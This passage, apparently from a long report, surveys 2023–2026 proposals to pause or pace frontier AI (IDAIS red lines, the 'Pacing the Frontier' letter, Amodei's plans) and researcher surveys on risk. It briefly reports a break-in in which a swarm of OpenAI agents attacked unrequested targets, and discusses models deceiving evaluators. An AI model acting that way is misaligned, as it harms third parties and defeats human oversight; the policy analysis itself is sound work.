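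Zeng's other remarks suggest that "a bit" could be a very long time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collects several of them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so it had reason to choose the quotations that most favoured its position. In 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that nobody had given superintelligence practical reasons to protect humankind, and that this "may take decades to achieve". On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. If he is right on both points, a halt until developers could show that superintelligence was safe might last for decades.

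Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also led a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. According to AI Safety in China, the report proposes international emergency procedures for when someone identifies a catastrophic risk, including suspending risky experiments and halting the release of models. This is more limited than the 2025 prohibition, which would apply without waiting for a warning.

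The interview with Zeng shows that a scientist at a Chinese state institute can argue publicly for slowing down, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree. Zeng's views may also be closer to Gao Wen's than their conclusions suggest, because the superintelligence Zeng describes would probably be among the systems Gao wants to restrict.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023. Its statements are the best evidence that senior researchers in China and the West can agree on particular limits. Zeng signed the first three statements, and Xue Lan, who moderated the Hong Kong panel, signed several. Other signers included Li Hang, head of research at the Chinese company ByteDance, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

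In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power.
- No system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.
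- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show that their systems wouldn't cross the red lines. The signers also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account, reports that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", though this doesn't commit the government to anything.

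The Venice statement, six months later, comes closest to a pause. It asks developers of the most capable models for a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that a system's design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before a developer trained the model further or released it. A developer without a convincing case would have to stop, but others could continue. Models below the capability thresholds would need only limited testing.

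In Shanghai in 2025, the scientists focused on deception by AI systems. They asked for safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that an international body could help verify.

The latest meeting, in London on 17–19 April 2026, was mainly about people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement, in which the signers warned that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They asked governments and developers to agree on legally binding capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release. The delays, which wouldn't necessarily be permanent, would give people time to assess risks and repair weaknesses. The signers mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader risks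 ahead.

A company that delays a release could keep training its next model, so a delay doesn't pause development. Most of the dialogues' proposals are for testing, registration and verification. The ban on unapproved self-improvement goes further, but it would still allow self-improvement if people approved each step.

Some signers want more than the group statements ask for. Yao, Bengio, Russell, Hinton and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025 and the call for a prohibition three months later. Supporters of a prohibition can accept red lines as a step towards it, while other signers may want nothing stricter.

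### Objections and replies

Critics say a halt would deprive people of AI's benefits. The organisers of the 2025 statement reply that most of those benefits don't require superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said in Hardin's release that many people want powerful tools for science and medicine, but not AI designed to replace them.

This answer works well for specialised systems but less well for general-purpose models, because the same improvement might both help a model find new drugs and bring its developer closer to superintelligence. Bengio acknowledged in the same release that more capable AI "could unlock solutions to major global challenges", so a long ban could delay those solutions even if most existing tools remained available.

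The London signers argued that an AI catastrophe could turn the public against useful AI, just as the Chernobyl disaster still holds back nuclear power even though modern reactors are much safer. That is a good reason to prevent accidents, but it can support strict safety rules as well as a pause or a ban.

Another objection is that nobody could tell when a ban on superintelligence should take effect. Developers improve models step by step, and no accepted test shows when a model becomes superintelligent. The Venice statement partly answers this with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Regulators would act at these thresholds, without having to identify the exact point of danger. But they would still need tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool, and the Shanghai signers' own evidence of deception makes such tests harder to trust.

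The conditions for ending the ban are even less clear. The 2025 statement doesn't specify which scientists must agree or how many, so a determined minority might be able to keep the ban in place indefinitely. Nor does it specify which country's public must support superintelligence. The organisers cited a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the prohibition would affect people everywhere. Russell replies that the proposal simply requires "adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. That makes the demand sound reasonable, but regulators would still have to decide what counts as adequate.

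Finally, companies or governments might cheat, and each is less willing to stop first because it fears its rivals won't follow. The 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause but didn't explain how anyone would verify it. The dialogue statements are more practical. In Beijing, the scientists proposed giving countries access to global markets only if their rules met international standards, which would make open refusal expensive.

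To detect secret violations, the Venice signers suggested independent audits, software records of what developers had done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They noted that trusted verification has helped hostile states reach agreements before. But they called for governments and philanthropists to fund research on these methods, and said only that states "may" one day be able to use them to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

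## The case for preparing the means to slow down

A pause or ban would need verification methods that nobody has finished building. Some researchers who don't want to stop now still think governments should build these methods, so that countries could slow AI development together if it became too dangerous. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic compared the current situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal. He and Marina Favaro had just written in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

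Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, made the argument in more detail in a comment that akrolsmir copied from the website of *Pacing the Frontier*. She called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. But she thought it would be unsafe to invent a way of pacing AI during a crisis, because pacing is hard to design and a bad design could do more harm than good. She wanted researchers to develop and test the tools beforehand and base them on measured risks instead of arbitrary thresholds.

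Like the case for insurance, this argument works even if the danger is uncertain, provided that the burden of preparing is much smaller than the harm it might prevent. The argument is weaker if preparing to slow down becomes an excuse for not slowing down, or if the tools would themselves be dangerous, for example because a government could use them to halt research for bad reasons.

### Pacing the Frontier

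*Pacing the Frontier* made a single request on 28 July 2026, for the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signers reasoned that leading companies may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Society may therefore need to "buy time" for security and oversight. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone at once.

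According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code. Writing code is only part of research, but Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, said that models were also taking on more of the design and analysis of experiments every month.

The signers disagreed about when to use the tools. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path that lacked "a near-future negotiated slowdown", and OpenAI's Micah Carroll thought countries might soon want an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to shift more effort to safety research without slowing research overall. Only 70 people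 left public comments on the first day, so these views may not be typical.

### The signatures

The number of signers grew from 1,134 at launch to 1,224 the next day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signers on 30 July, and Willison gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August.

Besides Amodei and Clark, the best-known signers included Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence, had signed by 2 August.

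Of the people who signed on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 included staff of Microsoft, Amazon, the French company Mistral and two newer AI companies, Thinking Machines and Inherent. thezvi noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

Nobody on the first day's list gave a Chinese company as their employer. The list includes an employer even for the 267 people who signed anonymously, but it doesn't cover the roughly 190 who signed over the next five days. The absence of Chinese companies is poor evidence that their staff disagree, because the request was addressed to the US government. An engineer in Beijing would have had little reason to sign it and might have taken a risk by doing so.

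OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", if development accelerates enough, and Altman said the company had helped shape the wording. Staff who signed were therefore not purely protesting against their employers, and signing was probably easier at a company whose leaders had endorsed the statement. Even so, almost a quarter of those who signed on the first day withheld their names.

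Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared the number of signers on the evening of 28 July with the number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

About 4% of the three companies' combined staff had signed. Even if all 1,324 signers on 2 August had worked at these companies, the share would have been about 5%. The Google DeepMind figure may be too high, because the 199 signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

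These figures show roughly what share of employees were willing to sign within a day, not how many agreed with the statement. They also don't show what share of researchers signed, because both the signers and the LinkedIn totals include other staff. thezvi observed that far more than 4% of the most prominent people had signed. Anthropic's higher share might mean that its staff are more worried, or that they found it easier to sign after their chief executive did.

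### Amodei's September proposal

Jacob Coxon, one of the July signers, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. In September Coxon left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei went further than the July statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must actually slow improvements to their models, though without halting training.

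Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

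Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. He compared studying alignment risks in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

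His comparison can also be used against his argument. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn about today's models from them, today's may also be too weak for learning about superintelligence. Extra time would still help with the failures that current models show, such as attacking other companies' servers.

The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

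1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

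Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. The commitment opened Anthropic to inspection but didn't oblige it to slow down. The second step depends on rivals and also on governments, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, even for safety. The third step depends on countries such as China. Amodei wanted pacing to preserve the American lead in AI, so how much slowing he would accept without China depends on how far behind Chinese developers are.

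### What the other companies offered

Altman and Musk both supported Amodei but offered different things. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that OpenAI matched the commitment to outside evaluators. Altman said, without giving a speed, that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that safety checks were worth the tradeoff.

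Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written that the company supported working with other labs, with or without government help. He also promised that OpenAI would advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which it could do without slowing down itself. None of these statements made OpenAI's position depend on China. Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

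Musk reposted the essay and wrote "Dario is right", but he didn't commit xAI to anything by doing so. Earlier in the summer he had suggested that the heads of the major labs meet to discuss safety, and that competitors get a week or two to review each other's new models. He thought rivals would have the expertise and the incentive to find problems, while government officials would struggle to judge a model. His suggestion depends on rivals taking part, but it doesn't mention China.

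Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, said Amodei's plan was heading in the right direction but its details needed work. He had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models, probably funded by the industry. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown, writing that every lab already has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace. But his chief scientist, Zhao, had signed the July statement and commented that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for.

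### Whether it delays a needed halt

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the July signers had understated the danger. In comments that thezvi quotes, he wrote that authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. He also objected to using the extra time to "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight", because he expects neither to work against a machine that keeps making itself more intelligent.

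thezvi replied that the wording was vague on purpose. It let people who disagree about the size of the danger sign the same request, and a stronger text would have had fewer signers. That is a good defence of the statement as a way to build support. It doesn't answer Soares's doubt that security measures would work.

Critics judged Amodei's plan more harshly because he had said the danger was near. In her column *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Parmy Olson (2026) pointed to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h when the only safe choice was to stop the car.

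Amodei put numbers on his proposal on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that would improve the capabilities of later models. This wait is in addition to the six-week training delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

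The difference matters if AI goes through several generations quickly. Häggström assumed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. In that case, Anthropic's voluntary waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks in total, far less than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The legal version's waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because developers could continue their research with older models during each wait, but the legal version might still come close to Amodei's aim.

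In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei answered people who want a complete stop by rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He had also argued in September that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. His argument about risk is convincing only if developers would recognise the warning signs in time, which Soares and Häggström doubt.

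Supporters of a halt also have reason to back the July request, because an international ban would need much of the same machinery as a slowdown, including inspections. thezvi, for example, endorsed the request but thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe safety problems at once. The risk for them is that governments spend years preparing and never decide to act. The request does little to prevent that, because the signers didn't specify a deadline or a danger level that would trigger a slowdown.

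### Whom a slowdown would protect

In July, many critics made the opposite complaint. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed accusations of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Some critics also asked why companies wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

The companies answer that a lab that stops alone falls behind while the danger remains. Anthropic argued in its June report that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a coordinated one, as Fudan University noted. But companies have taken small steps alone. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic accepted its six-week delay. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement but wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms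 voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Dave Karpf accepted Amodei's warning about a commercial race but objected to letting him lead the response. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing but warned that a handful of organisations must not control it.

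Their objection applies most directly to Musk's idea of competitors reviewing each other and to an industry-funded standards body, and less to the July statement, whose signers asked for government action. Even so, some signers shared the concern. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown concentrate power in a few hands, and that a mechanism invented during a crisis would probably be bad. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture and did not trust governments with such powerful technology.

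Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on its design. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would restrict the leaders most and give others time to catch up. Expensive audits would help the leaders, as Liu Dian complained. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models might "slow access without slowing the frontier", because companies could keep their most advanced systems for private use. The leaders would then have an advantage that nobody outside could see.

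Some critics also suspect that the plan protects the American lead, a version of the Chinese charge of containment. Amodei's wish to keep that lead is evidence for this. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, one of the July signers, also wanted the United States to avoid slowing down while its competitors advanced. The US Treasury secretary rejected a pause altogether "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported.

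Other signers thought preparation could change what each side expects. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to start by disclosing more domestically about their training runs, internal use of models and pace of progress, while governments developed ways to verify an international agreement. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination will become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs can see that the others also want to slow down. The July statement had no known signers from Chinese companies, so it couldn't show that people in China want to slow down.

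## How many researchers hold each view: international surveys

Surveys can estimate what share of researchers want AI development to slow down, which signatures can't show. In the most detailed survey, from October 2023, about 39% of researchers preferred faster progress, about 35% preferred slower progress, and the rest were content with the speed at the time. Researchers agreed more widely that safety research deserves higher priority and that developers should bear responsibility for what their systems do. The surveys with detailed results all took place before the incidents and slowdown proposals of 2026, so they don't measure current opinion.

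### The preferred speed of progress

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey from 5 to 24 October, about seven months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and published the results in a journal two years later. They asked which speed of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. They answered as follows:

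- Much slower: 5%
- Somewhat slower: 30%
- Current speed: 27%
- Somewhat faster: 23%
- Much faster: 16%

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.

The instruction to assume equal effects removed the objection that rivals would overtake whoever slowed first. The 35% is therefore closer to the share who would have welcomed a coordinated slowdown than to the share who wanted their own country to slow down alone. Even with that instruction, most respondents didn't choose a slower speed. But only 16% chose "much faster", so the answers don't support the idea that researchers wanted to race ahead either.

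The question is a poor measure of support for a pause. A six-month halt would cut total progress over five years by about a tenth if work then resumed at its old speed, so a supporter of the 2023 letter could reasonably have chosen "somewhat slower". Someone who wanted an indefinite halt would probably have chosen "much slower". The question also covered AI as a whole, so a researcher who wanted to ban superintelligence but speed up medical AI might have chosen "somewhat faster". And because the question didn't mention governments, some of the 35% may have wanted slower progress without wanting a law to slow it.

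The meaning of "current speed" has changed too. About 62% of respondents wanted progress to be no faster than it was in late 2023. If Amodei is right that AI has sped up since about the summer of 2026, some people who chose "current speed" in 2023 might now think AI is moving too fast, even if they still want the same speed as before. Others may have got used to the faster pace.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that respondents expected advanced AI earlier than previous groups had, but it doesn't show whether the balance between researchers who want faster development and those who want slower development changed. A researcher who expects powerful AI sooner might want more time to prepare, or might be pleased.

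Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers who had written AI-related preprints whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". They also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining the term. 51% agreed that it is, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. According to Tech Brew (2025), they were also more likely to see more benefits than risks overall.

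Yet 5% of the same group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Enthusiasts and the most worried researchers therefore seem to share the belief that AGI is coming, though there are more enthusiasts.

The two teams' questions about speed aren't interchangeable. The UCL statement's phrase "as quickly as possible" could suggest a disregard for safety, so someone who answered "somewhat faster" in the AI Impacts survey might reject the statement.

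### Regulation and responsibility

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked the most direct question about regulation. It asked 1,013 AI experts based in the United States whether they were more worried that regulation would be too weak or too strict, and published the results in April 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results as showing that both the experts and the American public wanted more regulation, even though the experts were more optimistic about AI. The survey covered only one country, and the experts were not necessarily researchers. Those who want more regulation may also want different kinds, such as privacy rules or licences for frontier models.

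In the UCL survey, two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers of earlier technologies had often found it easy to shift responsibility to users. The result is also a mild problem for anyone who wants to regulate only the uses of AI, since most respondents held the creators responsible too. But "responsible" could mean legally liable or only morally to blame, so a respondent could agree with the statement and still oppose a liability law.

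Almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people, and women agreed more strongly than men. This is weak evidence of support for regulation, because someone who wants very few rules can still want regulators to apply them fairly.

The UCL team also asked a more concrete question, about training data. Only one respondent in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted some constraint, such as a right for creators to opt out. The strictest option, which would require companies to get a creator's explicit permission, had the support of 47% of academics and 43% of researchers in industry. The difference was not statistically significant, so industry researchers were about as willing as academics to accept a rule that could raise their own employers' costs. The rule would protect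 creators rather than address the dangers of frontier AI, although a strict version could slow training by reducing the supply of data.

Support for more safety research is easier to establish. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. In 2023, 70% of the researchers they surveyed thought society should give it higher priority, compared with 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. About 65% of respondents didn't want slower progress, so if both figures hold for researchers in general, at least 35% of researchers wanted more safety research without a slowdown. Part of its appeal may be that it doesn't require anyone to stop working.

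The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 of its members about the aims of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The first option is hard to object to, and a company could claim to be doing both. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which gave them a practical reason not to pursue it directly, whether or not they thought it dangerous.

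| Survey | Respondents | Main results on pace, rules and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 conference and journal authors; 15% response rate | 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster; 70% wanted more priority for safety research; median probability of extinction or similar was 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 authors at leading AI venues | Described as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" |
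| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 preprint authors; 7.6% of those invited began the survey and 4% entered the analysis | Two thirds held creators responsible for AI's impacts; almost all wanted regulators to consider different groups; 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry |
| Pew Research Center, published April 2025 | 1,013 AI experts in the United States | Experts, like the public, wanted more regulation |
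| AAAI | 475 members | 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI |

### Why the surveys seem to disagree about risk

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys are often said to contradict each other about whether researchers fear human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The UCL team later published an article with the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

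The 5% is the probability that a typical respondent gave to a catastrophe, whereas the 3.4% is the share of written answers that named existential risk when the UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

Both results could come from the same people. Suppose that 100 researchers each see a 5% chance of human extinction and are almost certain that criminals will misuse AI. They would all answer 5% if asked how likely extinction is, but if asked for their greatest worry, they might all name criminals, and nobody would appear to be concerned about extinction. The UCL subtitle therefore goes further than the evidence, which shows only that few researchers put existential risk first.

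Headlines about the 2023 survey also simplified the question. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions, all covering "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This would include an outcome in which people survived under the permanent control of machines. AI Impacts says that it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

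In the version that asked simply about future AI advances, the median was 5%, but 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for this version, which is higher than the median because some respondents gave very high numbers.

The UCL figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Alignment and control was a separate category, at 4%, as was human disempowerment, at 1%. If all of these count as fears of losing control to AI, the total could be as high as 8.4%, or lower if some answers fell into more than one of these categories. That is more than double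 the published figure, but still less than a tenth of the answers.

Respondents to the surveys gave broadly similar answers about ordinary harms. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserved, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. Respondents to the UCL survey who picked harms from a list also put disinformation among their top three, along with cybercrime and the use of data without consent.

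Researchers can be optimistic about AI and also fear it. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

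The important disagreement for policy is about how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss. A researcher might worry about fraud every day and still think a 5% chance of extinction is a better reason to slow AI down. The UCL question allowed only one answer, so such people can't be identified from the responses.

### The dispute over probability questions

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object mainly to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that AI Impacts treated its respondents as experts with special access to the future, and note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In their view, asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They wanted to learn how researchers see AI's risks, and did not claim that the answers would predict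 anything.

Part of this criticism is unfair to the 2023 survey, which also included the eleven scenarios, from misinformation to loneliness, and found plenty of disagreement. But the doubts about the probabilities are well founded. One version of the extinction question asked about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI in general. Yet the median answer was 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one. Different respondents answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have been comparable. Most likely, the mention of losing control made people think of the danger more vividly.

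The format of the answer may matter even more. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the same form. Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the usual question. AI Impacts replies that only one experiment has found this effect, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% would probably have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable answer to the idea that respondents rounded up, but it doesn't show which format gets closer to what people believe.

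Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was about 50%. The audience had chosen to attend and was not a sample of AI researchers. Critics of AI Impacts suspect that worried researchers were likewise more willing to take its survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that expert surveys attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field.

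AI Impacts has a good reply to the charge that activists produced its result. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and people with a strong interest in the danger can't have been responsible for that. But this also supports the UCL team's argument, because it means some of the "expert" estimates came from people who had barely considered the question.

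Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, gives two other reasons for asking the questions. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that. Governments also have to guess about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology or speed it up, so it is better to hear the guesses of people who know the technology. She accepts that the forecasts aren't highly reliable. The survey is still good evidence that concern was widespread among researchers in 2023, but the 5% figure is not reliable enough to use in calculating how long a pause should last.

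In October 2025, AI Impacts called the UCL survey's methods worse in most relevant ways, citing the 4% response rate and the lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. It also criticised the UCL team for choosing whom to survey by a process that wasn't transparent, and for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

O'Donovan and colleagues' paper, published five months later, deals with some of this. They searched four computer science categories on the preprint server for papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited authors at random from the results. They analysed only completed questionnaires with a ticked consent box, which probably accounts for the exclusions. Low participation remains a weakness. AI Impacts offered respondents $50 and kept its invitation vague, while the UCL team paid nothing. O'Donovan and colleagues accept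 that the people who chose to respond are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

An open question has the clear advantage of not suggesting an answer. The UCL survey didn't prompt respondents to think about extinction, so the 3.4% who mentioned it did so on their own. AI Impacts concedes that AI researchers seem, anecdotally, to express more concern about other issues. The two teams therefore disagree less about the facts than their criticism of each other suggests.

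### Opinion since the surveys

Many of these answers depended on assumptions about timing that researchers may no longer share. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a combined forecast centred on 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task. They also considered an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, but most saw such an explosion as a danger for later decades.

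By July 2026, self-improving AI had become a practical concern for the company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. That September, Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described how a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers had moved the subject to the centre of public debate. Researchers who preferred "current speed" in 2023 gave their answers before any of this happened.

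In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic staff with those of American adults. They found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Not all of the staff are researchers, and people who expect fast progress don't necessarily want it. In the UCL survey, people who thought AGI was inevitable were more eager to hurry, but many of the Anthropic employees who signed the July statement wanted a way to slow down.

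A new survey suggests that opinion has moved towards restraint. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023 only 35% had preferred slower progress. However, a news report is weaker evidence than a survey team's own account of its methods, and a different group of researchers could produce a gap this large even if nobody had changed their mind. The 2023 question was also about all AI progress, while the new result concerns frontier AI and combines people who would slow it with people who would stop it. Someone who wanted faster progress in 2023 because of what AI could do for medicine might already have favoured slowing frontier development.

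## Surveys and interviews of researchers in China

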